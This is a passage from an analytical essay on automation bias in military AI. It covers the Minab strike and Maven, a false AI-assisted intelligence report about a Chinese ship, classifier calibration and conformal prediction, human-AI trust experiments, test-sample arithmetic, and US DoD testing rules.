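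The officials also named causes other than reliance on AI. The order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the strike would have gone ahead if the staff using Maven had trusted it less.

It is also uncertain whether this was automation bias in the strict sense, because the people who approved the target may not have had contrary evidence available. The playground was visible in satellite images, but investigators also blame outdated imagery, so the approvers may have been looking at old pictures. The analyst's note was in a system that they may never have opened. If they had neither current images nor the note, their position was closer to that of the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado than to that of a drone operator with clear video.

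Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that copies existing military procedures can speed up this kind of error. His account fits Minab better than the idea that a machine misled its operators, because the false assumption there was years old and the faster process gave people less chance to question it.

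### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported another error from the war with Iran. As Keating retells it, the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was entirely false. An analyst had produced it with AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident had almost started a war.

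Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but he notes that CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The analyst may have ignored contrary evidence, or may have asked a question that the software could not answer from the data it had. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

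The case also shows that f depends on whose decisions are counted. The analyst accepted the error, but the military as a whole caught it before anyone boarded the ship, so the case would be a failure in a study of analysts but a success in a study of boarding operations.

### Image classifiers and language models

Neither Minab nor the Chinese ship is known to involve a learned classifier, though commentators often discuss both as failures of military AI. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, while a language model writes text and can combine many documents into an assessment that no sensor produced. Maven contains both, and the public accounts of Minab don't establish what either did with the school's record. The kind of AI involved in the ship case is unknown.

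The difference matters because classifiers and language models fail in different ways. Language models tend to make errors that look ordinary, while ARI worries that classifiers make strange ones. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a language model that attributes a nonexistent article to a real author. A reader who doesn't look up the article has no reason to be suspicious. If people are most likely to let through ordinary-looking mistakes, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found, language models could deepen automation bias for almost the opposite reason to the one ARI gives for classifiers.

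Someone reading a language model's summary may also be further from the evidence than a drone operator who sees video beside the label. An officer who reads that a ship is carrying nuclear components has only that sentence to judge by, unless it comes with sources and he has time to open them.

### Orders, habits and missing records

Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could cause harm by instructing its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute that harm to the organisation's leaders, not to automation bias in the operator. These two causes are easy to tell apart in a survey, where each person answers alone and has no orders, but much harder to tell apart in Gaza or at Central Command. There, commanders set the pace, the staffing and the required level of confidence, and an operator who stopped to check every target would fall behind. The reports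 from both wars fit operators who believed the software, who doubted it but had no time to act on their doubts, or who did what they had been told.

The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is compatible with those reports, because the cadets judged one aircraft at a time, could see the evidence, and had no commander waiting for the answer. The same people might behave differently after a month in a targeting cell. An experiment could test this by giving teams of officers a quota of targets and mixing some outdated records in with the rest.

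The wars could supply better evidence if armies recorded whether each recommendation matched what was really at the site, and counted the wrong recommendations that reviewers stopped as well as those they approved. An army that doesn't check afterwards can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

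## Can uncertainty outputs restore calibrated trust?

A defender of learned classifiers could reply that operators can use confidence scores to decide which labels to check. If most errors have low scores, checking those labels could lower f, the rate at which operators follow wrong advice, by more than the classifiers' high accuracy raises it.

Other kinds of software can express doubt too. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) describes a way to combine evidence that is imprecise or conflicting, or that concerns an object outside the list of known identities. Such a method can treat a missing transponder reply as evidence for "enemy, or friend with a dead transponder" without favouring either. Confidence scores are therefore an advantage over a bare symbol like the one on the Patriot display in 2003, but not over every system engineers could build without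 a neural network.

### Do the scores match the accuracy?

Scores are called calibrated when they match the share of labels that are right. This is a property of the software, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the person using it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted labels into bins by score, compared the average score in each bin with the share of labels that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

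ECE = sum over bins of (labels in bin / all labels) × |share correct − average score|

Here is an invented example with 100 labels and three bins.

| Scores | Labels | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 86% | 10 points | 5 points |

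The ECE is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 percentage points. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 points, and one that sorted small pictures into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5 points. These results surprised them because networks from a decade earlier had been well calibrated.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.80 has an ECE of zero, but an operator can't use its scores to decide what to check. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong), does pick up this weakness. For the uniform classifier it is

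0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

A classifier with the same 80% accuracy might assign 0.95 confidence to 60% of its labels and 0.575 to the rest. If the labels in each group are correct exactly that often, its Brier score is about 0.13 (lower is better).

Averages can also hide a condition in which the scores are far too high. Suppose labels that score about 0.90 are right 91% of the time over desert and 25% over snow, and 1% of the images show snow while the rest show desert. Overall, the labels are right 90.3% of the time, so the scores look almost perfectly calibrated, although those over snow are 65 points too high.

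### Correcting the scores

Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, called temperature scaling, worked best on most of their tests. Engineers divide every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before they apply the softmax formula. They choose the T that minimises the usual training penalty, −ln(p), on labelled images the network did not train on.

In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave confidence scores of 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for bus. With T = 2, the raw scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence scores become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. For the network with an ECE of 16.5 points, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3 points.

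The correction changes no labels, so the network makes the same errors. If there are only two labels, it doesn't change the order of the scores either, so a crew that checks the 100 images with the lowest scores will check the same 100 images. The corrected numbers are easier to interpret, but they don't help this crew find more errors.

Temperature scaling also does not reliably lower the scores of unfamiliar objects. In the toy classifier that measured only a vehicle's length, an 18-metre bus scored 0.9999999997 as a rocket launcher. With T = 2, a typical launcher's score falls from 0.98 to 0.88, but the bus still scores 0.99998. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose T come from the same distribution as those the network will classify later. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration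 worsened under distribution shift.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, explain the standard method. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled images, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the 99 images, none of which it trained on.
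2. For each image, subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the network gave the truth little weight.
3. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.95.
4. For each new image, keep every label that scores at least 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

For the image above, with its original scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the screen would show "tank or truck". In general, with n images and an allowed error rate of α, engineers take the result whose rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

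The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds for any network, however bad, though a worse network needs larger sets.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new images together would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if an army collects its 99 images over desert and then flies over snow. If the correct label scores below 0.05 on 30% of the snow images, the sets contain the correct label only 70% of the time, while the screen still displays 90%.

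Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not extend to subgroups. For example, if 2% of vehicles are buses and the sets contain the right label for only 40% of buses, the average is still 90% if coverage is about 91% for all other vehicles.

How prediction sets behave under distribution shift depends on how the network fails. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, damaged photographs with heavy blur and artificial snow and frost. The network became less sure, so the sets grew much larger and still contained the right label at a good rate. The toy classifier would instead report only "rocket launcher" for the bus, because the alternative scores almost nothing. Even a larger set couldn't contain the right label, because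 the classifier has no "bus" label.

### Do people use the sets well?

Cresswell and colleagues had 450 people name objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in online comments, or decide what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the network's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets, which contained the correct label about as often as the sets of three. Conformal sets led to the most accurate answers in all three tasks, and helped most when they contained a single label.

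On the emotion task, people shown conformal sets were right 59% of the time, and people shown sets of three labels were right 55% of the time. The network's top label was right 67% of the time, so on this task the software alone would have done better than either group. Participants couldn't simply follow the top label because the sets didn't show which label ranked first.

Participants who saw conformal sets on that task chose an answer from the set 92% of the time, matching the rate at which the sets were supposed to contain the right answer. This is consistent with calibrated trust, but it doesn't show that participants rejected the sets that were wrong, because ignoring a random 8% of the sets would produce the same figure.

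Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues got a less favourable result with 600 people and a choice of 1,000 labels. On undamaged photographs, people with conformal sets were less accurate than people who saw the network's top choices with their scores. On damaged ones, the sets gave some advantage. The length of the sets may explain the difference from the other experiment. In a trial run on 25,000 undamaged images, 56% of the sets had at most one label, but about 5% had more than 100, too many for anyone to check during an air raid. Military classifiers often have far fewer labels, so long sets would be less of a problem.

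Conformal prediction theory also does not fully define how someone should best use a prediction set, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. "Tank or bus" could mean scores of 0.90 and 0.08, or 0.50 and 0.48, and an officer deciding whether to fire might treat these very differently. A set does have the advantage over a bare number of naming the alternative, so an analyst who sees "rocket launcher or bus" knows to look for windows.

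### Withholding the label

Software can also abstain, giving no label when the score is below a threshold and passing the image to a person. In the earlier example, 15 of the 20 errors in 1,000 labels were among the 100 labels with the lowest scores. If the software withholds those 100 labels, the other 900 contain 5 errors, a rate of about 0.6%.

Abstention has an advantage over a warning beside the label, because the analyst can't accept a wrong label that the software hasn't shown. He has to form his own judgement, which may still be wrong.

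Withholding low-confidence labels creates extra work for analysts, and the work grows as conditions get worse. If 600 of 1,000 images taken over snow fall below the confidence threshold and the analysts have time for only 100, they can examine one in six of the unlabelled images. Their commander can leave the rest unlabelled, or lower the threshold and restore the labels most likely to be wrong. A crew that may be facing a ballistic missile cannot wait when a label is missing, although a targeting cell usually can.

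### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate program can test whether an input resembles the training data, without relying on the classifier's confidence. In the toy example, suppose launchers in the training images averaged 9 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre. An 18-metre bus is 18 standard deviations from that average. A rule that rejects anything more than four standard deviations from every known group would reject the bus, even though the classifier gives it a nearly perfect confidence score.

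A 9-metre bus would pass this test, so engineers need to measure more than length. With a real network, they can compare the values in its inner layers with those that the training images produced. But these values depend on which features the network learned to detect. If it learned partly from the ground around vehicles, as Shaya's networks apparently did, an unfamiliar vehicle on familiar ground might produce values close to those from the training images.

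Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. This fails when the networks make the same mistakes. Another method makes small random changes to the input and checks whether the label changes. It would miss the error on the 18-metre bus, because the toy classifier would still be almost certain that the bus was a launcher at 17.5 or 18.5 metres.

Shaya's proposal to compare the radar's viewing angle with the angles in the training library avoids these problems, because the angle comes from the sensor. Similar checks could use the season, the region or the type of camera, but all these checks catch only the differences an engineer thought to list.

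### Pilots and changing confidence

The most encouraging result with trained professionals comes from McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 paper, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

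McGuirl and Sarter argue that knowing an aid's overall reliability can't help a pilot decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether its current advice is right. Updated confidence information gives him a reason to treat right and wrong advice differently.

Part of the benefit may depend on being able to try again. A pilot whose aircraft is still losing lift can tell that something is wrong and change his response, but a missile crew rarely gets a second attempt after firing. The experiment also shows what confidence information can do when it is informative, but not how often a real system would provide informative confidence information.

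In another icing simulation, Sarter and colleagues found that accurate advice helped pilots, but inaccurate advice left them worse off than having no aid. The harm was greatest when the icing was unfamiliar and when the display showed instructions instead of the aircraft's condition. A classifier output such as "object descending fast, no code, missile 0.6" would be closer to a report of condition than "engage", and the crew would still have to make a judgement.

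### Stated reliability in combat

Soldiers using some infantry combat identification systems also need to be told how reliable the systems are. A device on a soldier's rifle sends out a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with Patriot's "missile" labels, the chance that a silent target is an enemy depends on how many of the people nearby are friendly. If 5% of friendly transponders fail and enemies never reply, a silent target has about a 95% chance of being an enemy when half of the people are enemies, but only about a 51% chance when one in 20 is. A soldier who knows only that 95% of transponders work could badly misjudge a silent target in an area full of friendly troops. A classifier's confidence score may likewise be calibrated for one mixture of vehicles and wrong for another.

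People respond to stated confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task with an automated aid. They described the aid as an expert or a novice and varied the confidence it stated. Participants were more willing to comply with an expert aid that was highly confident. The accuracy of such statements therefore matters, since an army can program a display to state any number. The West Point cadets also deferred more to an adviser described as well tested, although it was wrong just as often.

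### Better trust without better decisions

People can trust a machine more when its confidence is higher without making better final decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time without help, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants were shown how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

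Participants who saw this statement relied on the AI considerably more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. By the usual definition, the scores improved trust calibration, but they didn't make final decisions more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy think this happened because the AI's confidence was low for the same people that participants found difficult. Suppose the machine is right 55% of the time on low-confidence cases and the person 50%. The person is right to trust the machine less on these cases, but overruling it still lowers accuracy. To improve on the machine's accuracy, the person needs information it lacks. In one version of the experiment, participants had each person's marital status and the AI didn't, but even this made no clear difference.

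Low scores may therefore be more useful to a drone operator with clear video than to a missile crew that sees only the classifier's own data. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a small gain.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people predicted incomes, credit risks and students' results. People who saw the AI's prediction did much better than those who had no help. People who also saw its uncertainty did slightly better still, though this further gain was barely significant. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display used a needle or dots, or whether it showed a single probability or a range.

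Only seven of the 148 participants who saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its predictions. The rest would have done at least as well if they had never overruled it.

The uncertainty information was also better than an army could expect. Marusich and colleagues generated it by adding random noise to each case and recording how the predictions varied, then used the correct answers to verify that the results were well calibrated. They say this method would be "reckless and naive" without the correct answers and don't intend it for real use. A classifier in combat doesn't have those answers when it labels a new object.

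More recent work hasn't found a simple way around these problems. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, and after also seeing explanations, 48.8%, even though their confidence had risen. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people. For each one-point rise in a participant's confidence in their own answer, the odds that they adopted a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. An operator therefore weighs a displayed score against their own confidence, which may be just as badly calibrated.

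*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) observes that most research on uncertainty still studies the AI alone. A better test would measure whether the person and the machine together can identify when they are likely to be wrong.

### When the numbers are wrong

Confidence scores that are too high can make people accept more of an AI's errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, in which 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

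| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help | Share of people who noticed that confidence was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 26% |

The rate at which people adopted the AI's wrong advice was 41% when its confidence scores were too high and 28% when they were accurate. Overstating confidence by just ten points produced this difference, whereas the Air Force's experimental program overstated its accuracy by about 65 points. Scores that were too low led people to reject more correct advice.

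In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised that the scores were wrong. Participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and their final accuracy didn't significantly improve.

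Participants could in principle have done better by mentally lowering each score, although knowing that scores are ten points too high on average doesn't reveal which ones are wrong. They seem to have drawn a broader conclusion, because they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before.

These results suggest that learned classifiers could deepen automation bias in a way that simple rule-based labels don't, because an operator might accept "rocket launcher, 0.97" when he would have questioned "rocket launcher" alone. However, none of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of label on military images, and a bare symbol can also look certain to a crew trained to trust it.

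### Scores in unfamiliar conditions

The central objection to confidence scores is that they are least reliable in the conditions where crews need them most. In an invented example of the harm this could do, a crew without scores catches half of the machine's errors. Once it has scores, it checks only the low-scoring labels, so it catches every error among them but misses every error among the high-scoring ones.

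| Conditions | Errors in 1,000 labels | Errors with low scores | f without scores | f with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 15 | 50% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 60 | 50% | 70% |

Confidence scores cut the number of uncaught errors from 10 to 5 in familiar conditions, but raise it from 100 to 140 in unfamiliar ones because the crew no longer checks high-scoring labels. The scores help this crew only if the share of errors with low scores is larger than the share the crew would have caught without them.

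Confidence scores often fall when conditions get worse, as with the larger conformal sets for damaged photographs, and this supports the use of uncertainty outputs. If 120 of the 200 errors in the table had low scores, f would be 40%, and the crew would still be better off. But the network's confidence may have fallen because blur and frost make an image harder to read. A sharp picture of an unfamiliar vehicle may not lower it.

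The army can also recalibrate the scores after it arrives somewhere new. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it needs far fewer labelled images than retraining does. With 200 images and an accuracy of about 70%, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 6 percentage points

A sample of 200 objects is enough to expose a 65-point error in the scores, but not a small error. Someone has to establish what each object really was, which may be slow or impossible behind enemy lines. The correction also goes out of date if the season or the enemy's equipment changes.

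A third reply is that crews could treat low scores as a reason for extra checks without treating high scores as permission to skip them. If the crew in the table also checked a random tenth of the high-scoring labels, it would find an average of 0.5 errors per 1,000 labels in familiar conditions and about 14 per 1,000 in unfamiliar ones. It would quickly learn that the scores had stopped working, but it would have to make roughly 90 more checks per 1,000 labels.

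### The cost of frequent warnings

A detector of unfamiliar inputs produces false alarms, so crews may learn to ignore it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar enough to be dangerous. If the detector flags 9 of them but also flags 5% of the 990 ordinary images, or about 50, then only 9 of its 59 warnings, or about 15%, are useful.

Engineers can make the detector stricter. If it flags 6 of the 10 dangerous images and 0.5% of the ordinary ones, it gives about 11 warnings, of which 55% are useful. It also misses four dangerous images, and a crew that has come to rely on warnings may not look at those. People can take the absence of a warning as reassurance, as the mammogram readers and the staff who used Maven may have done.

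The right setting depends on how people respond to misses and false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* automation, an article on warning systems, reports that the two affect users differently. It also reports that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, when they would do better to ignore it. So a crew might ignore a useful detector because of its false alarms, or keep following a classifier that no longer helps.

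A continuous confidence display, like the one the pilots had, doesn't interrupt anyone, but busy operators have to remember to look at it. Abstention doesn't depend on their attention in the same way, because the classifier gives no label.

Warnings are also useful only if the crew can act on them. If the Patriot display had shown "missile, 0.6" for the Tornado, the crew would have had a reason to look for more evidence, but little time and few ways to find it.

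## Can testing and training restore calibrated trust?

A crew that knows beforehand where a classifier fails doesn't have to rely on the classifier's uncertainty signals. To match crews' trust to the classifier's reliability, testers need to measure its error rate in each operating condition, collect known failures for use in training, and measure how many of its errors crews catch while using it.

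### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a classifier gets fewer than one label in 1,000 wrong. By the rule of three, if n trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so testers need about 3,000 error-free trials. They need about 4,750 trials if the test plan allows one error and about 6,300 if it allows two.

Such a test also rejects many good classifiers. One that errs once in 10,000 labels is ten times better than the army asked for, but its chance of getting through the test without an error is

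0.9999^3,000 ≈ 74%

so it would fail about one time in four.

The trials have to be independent. Three thousand video frames of 100 trucks may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, because a network that mislabels a truck in one frame is more likely to mislabel it in the next. One hundred error-free trials rule out only error rates above about 3%.

The trials also have to cover the conditions in which the classifier will be used. If only 30 of 3,000 error-free trials show snow, the error rate over snow could still be as high as 10%. Testing each condition separately takes many more trials, because desert, snow and city, each by day and by night, with and without decoys, make 12 conditions.

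| Claim, at 95% confidence | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 in one condition | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 in one condition | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 in each of 12 conditions | 36,000 |
| The same at each of four radar angles | 144,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 in one condition | 300,000 |

Some systems would need the figures in the last row of the table. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003, and software that misread one observation in 1,000 would have falsely reported 1,000 missiles for every million observations.

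Large faults can be found with far fewer test images. If a classifier is wrong 20% of the time over snow, the chance that it gets 30 independent snow images right is only about one in 800. Testers therefore need only a few dozen images per condition to show a crew where not to trust the software, though this works only for conditions they thought to include. They need thousands to prove that errors are as rare as the argument about learned classifiers assumes.

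### Unlisted conditions and new versions

Testers of a rule-based classifier can start from its criteria. The invented missile rule has four yes-or-no conditions, which give 16 combinations, and testers can try objects just above and below each threshold. They still have to work out what might produce those combinations in real airspace, such as a dead transponder or interference between neighbouring radars.

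A learned classifier has no such list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that the performance of AI models often depends heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Some of these conditions are easy to guess, such as a change of location. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Germany or Russia. Testers are less likely to think of other conditions, such as tanks without turrets.

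Retraining a network also may change nearly every weight, so trials of the old version are no longer direct evidence about the new one. Engineers can repeat tests on stored images in minutes, but if they keep adjusting the network until it does well on those images, a good score becomes a less and less reliable guide to how it will perform on new images.

A retrained network can make fewer errors and still leave its crew worse off. Suppose the old version makes 20 errors in 1,000 labels, all of kinds the crew has learned to expect, and the crew accepts 30% of them, or 6. The new version makes 15 errors, of which 5 are of the old kinds and 10 are of new kinds. If the crew accepts 80% of the unfamiliar ones, as in the earlier illustration, then

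5 × 30% + 10 × 80% = 9.5 uncaught errors

The machine makes a quarter fewer errors, but the crew lets through over half as many again until it learns the new pattern.

Rule-based software changes between versions too. Engineers had written a patch for Patriot's timing error before the Scud hit Dhahran in 1991. They can compare the old and new code line by line and focus their tests on the functions that use the altered lines, though a patch can still have unexpected side effects. A crew can learn about a tightened threshold from one sentence in a briefing, but engineers have to test a retrained network before they can summarise how it has changed.

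### Testing the crew together with the machine

All these trials measure e, the machine's error rate. Whether the crew's trust is calibrated depends on f, the share of errors that it accepts, and testers can only measure f when the machine is wrong. Estimating an f of about 50% to within 10 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 errors

even if all the responses are independent. With a classifier that errs on 0.2% of labels, a crew would have to work through 48,000 ordinary labels to meet that many.

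Testers can avoid this by choosing cases on which they know the machine does badly. In Joint Activity Testing, a method from civilian research, people do realistic tasks with the machine's help on cases where its advice is strong, mediocre or poor, and testers report results for each group separately. The method's developers describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

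In one study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes. When the predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse than without AI. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

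A loss of more than 100% here means that the ratings were the wrong way round. If participants without AI rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, a 120% loss would change the difference from 3 points to −0.6, so participants would worry slightly more about the patients who were safe. The algorithm's worst cases included some that nurses handled easily without it. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people usually kept their own answer when a machine was wrong about something easy, but they had committed to that answer before they saw the advice.

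An average would have hidden most of this. If the AI improved performance by 60% on nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 108% on the tenth, the average would be

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% ≈ 43% better

and a hospital might buy the tool on that figure. The developers chose cases to cover the algorithm's range, so their results show how people respond to misleading predictions, without showing how often a hospital would get one.

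An army could test missile crews in the same way. One group would manage a radio and launchers and have a minute to decide, with software that labelled a few friendly jets as missiles. A second group would see the same tracks without labels. The method does not depend on machine learning, and a test like this before 2003 might have shown how Patriot crews would treat a returning jet with a failed transponder.

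The developers admit that such tests are slow and expensive and take expertise to plan. This is a particular problem for learned classifiers, because engineers can retrain a network overnight, as contractors did with Maven, and rerun the software tests the next morning, but they can't assemble dozens of crews for every version. The old value of f applies to the new version only if its errors are much like the old ones. The developers also warn against relying on patches, since tests always miss some faults and a patch can add new ones. They would rather use testing to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

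### Training with failures

Kahn and colleagues list training, design and organisational processes as ways to reduce automation bias. Bahner and colleagues tested one kind of training, letting trainees experience the machine's failures, in a simulated process-control task. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could look up readings to check its advice. Participants who had experienced a few failures during training later checked more of the readings than those who had only heard that the aid could fail, but their own checking was still incomplete.

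In later experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a period of correct advice did. Some participants who followed wrong advice had looked at the readings that contradicted it. In the earlier formula, f = 1 − a × b × c, failure training seems to increase a, the chance that someone checks. It may increase b and c less, since a person can look at the right reading and miss its meaning or discount it.

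Practice with failures can also produce general suspicion, as in the hotel-review study by He and colleagues. Whether this suspicion does more good than harm depends on how often the labels are wrong. Suppose training raises the share of errors that a crew catches from 30% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct labels that it rejects from 1% to 3%. Over 10,000 labels, the effects are as follows:

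| Machine's error rate | Extra errors caught | Extra correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6 | about 200 |
| 20% | 600 | 160 |

In the first row, the crew rejects about 33 correct labels for each extra error it catches. That may be acceptable if rejecting a label only means a second look before an air strike, but not if it means failing to shoot at a real missile. In the second row, being more suspicious is worthwhile even if rejecting a correct label is as bad as accepting a wrong one.

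A crew that could be suspicious only in the second situation would get most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Instructors should therefore teach when the machine fails, as well as that it can fail. They could show trainees the same vehicle at a familiar radar angle and at one 30 degrees away, with the network's label each time. This also avoids a side effect of planting errors. Trainees who see ten errors in 200 labels may come to expect a 5% error rate from a machine that usually errs 0.2% of the time.

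General knowledge of AI looks less promising. It didn't predict which West Point cadets would follow wrong advice. The developers of Joint Activity Testing say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the label

Another remedy is to hide the machine's label until operators have recorded their own. This makes them look at the evidence every time, so it removes the weak form of automation bias. The strong form can remain, because operators can still abandon a correct answer when the label contradicts it.

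An army can reduce that risk by sending disagreements to a third person who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. Suppose the machine is wrong about 20 of 1,000 objects and the operator about 100, and that there are only two possible labels. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 objects

The third person would review the 116 disagreements, and only 2 of the machine's 20 errors would go unreviewed. If the operator makes the same mistake on half of the machine's errors, 10 would go unreviewed. People often do make the same mistakes as a machine. The cadets also answered first, and by the earlier estimate most of the AI errors they let through were mistakes they had already made.

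Neither the cadets' experiment nor the one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had a group that saw the advice first, so neither measured how much the order helps. The procedure also gives up much of the labour the software was supposed to save, because a person has to examine all 1,000 objects. An army could instead hide the label on a random 5% of images. That would keep analysts in practice and show commanders how often person and machine disagree, but it would not protect judgements on the other 95%. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide would hardly have time to form a view before seeing the software's label, and would have little else to base one on.

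### The American rules

US policy already requires much of this. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The armed services must test both kinds under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. They must also test later software changes and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require more testing. They must certify that operators are trained and periodically review whether the training explains the system's limits. These requirements apply to both rule-based and learned software.

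The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the previous version required them to "ensure" it. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no number of trials can guarantee that a classifier won't fail. But without a target error rate and a confidence level, nobody can calculate how many trials are enough.

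Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, but not from testing. This exemption appears to cover Patriot. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a platform like Maven, which proposes targets to a headquarters, may fall outside it.

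The 2024 manual has a wider scope and is more specific about testing. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, which addresses the problem of repeated tests on the same images. They must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's behaviour, including outside its expected conditions, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This is close to measuring f. But the manual doesn't specify what share of errors users must catch or require a comparison group without the aid.

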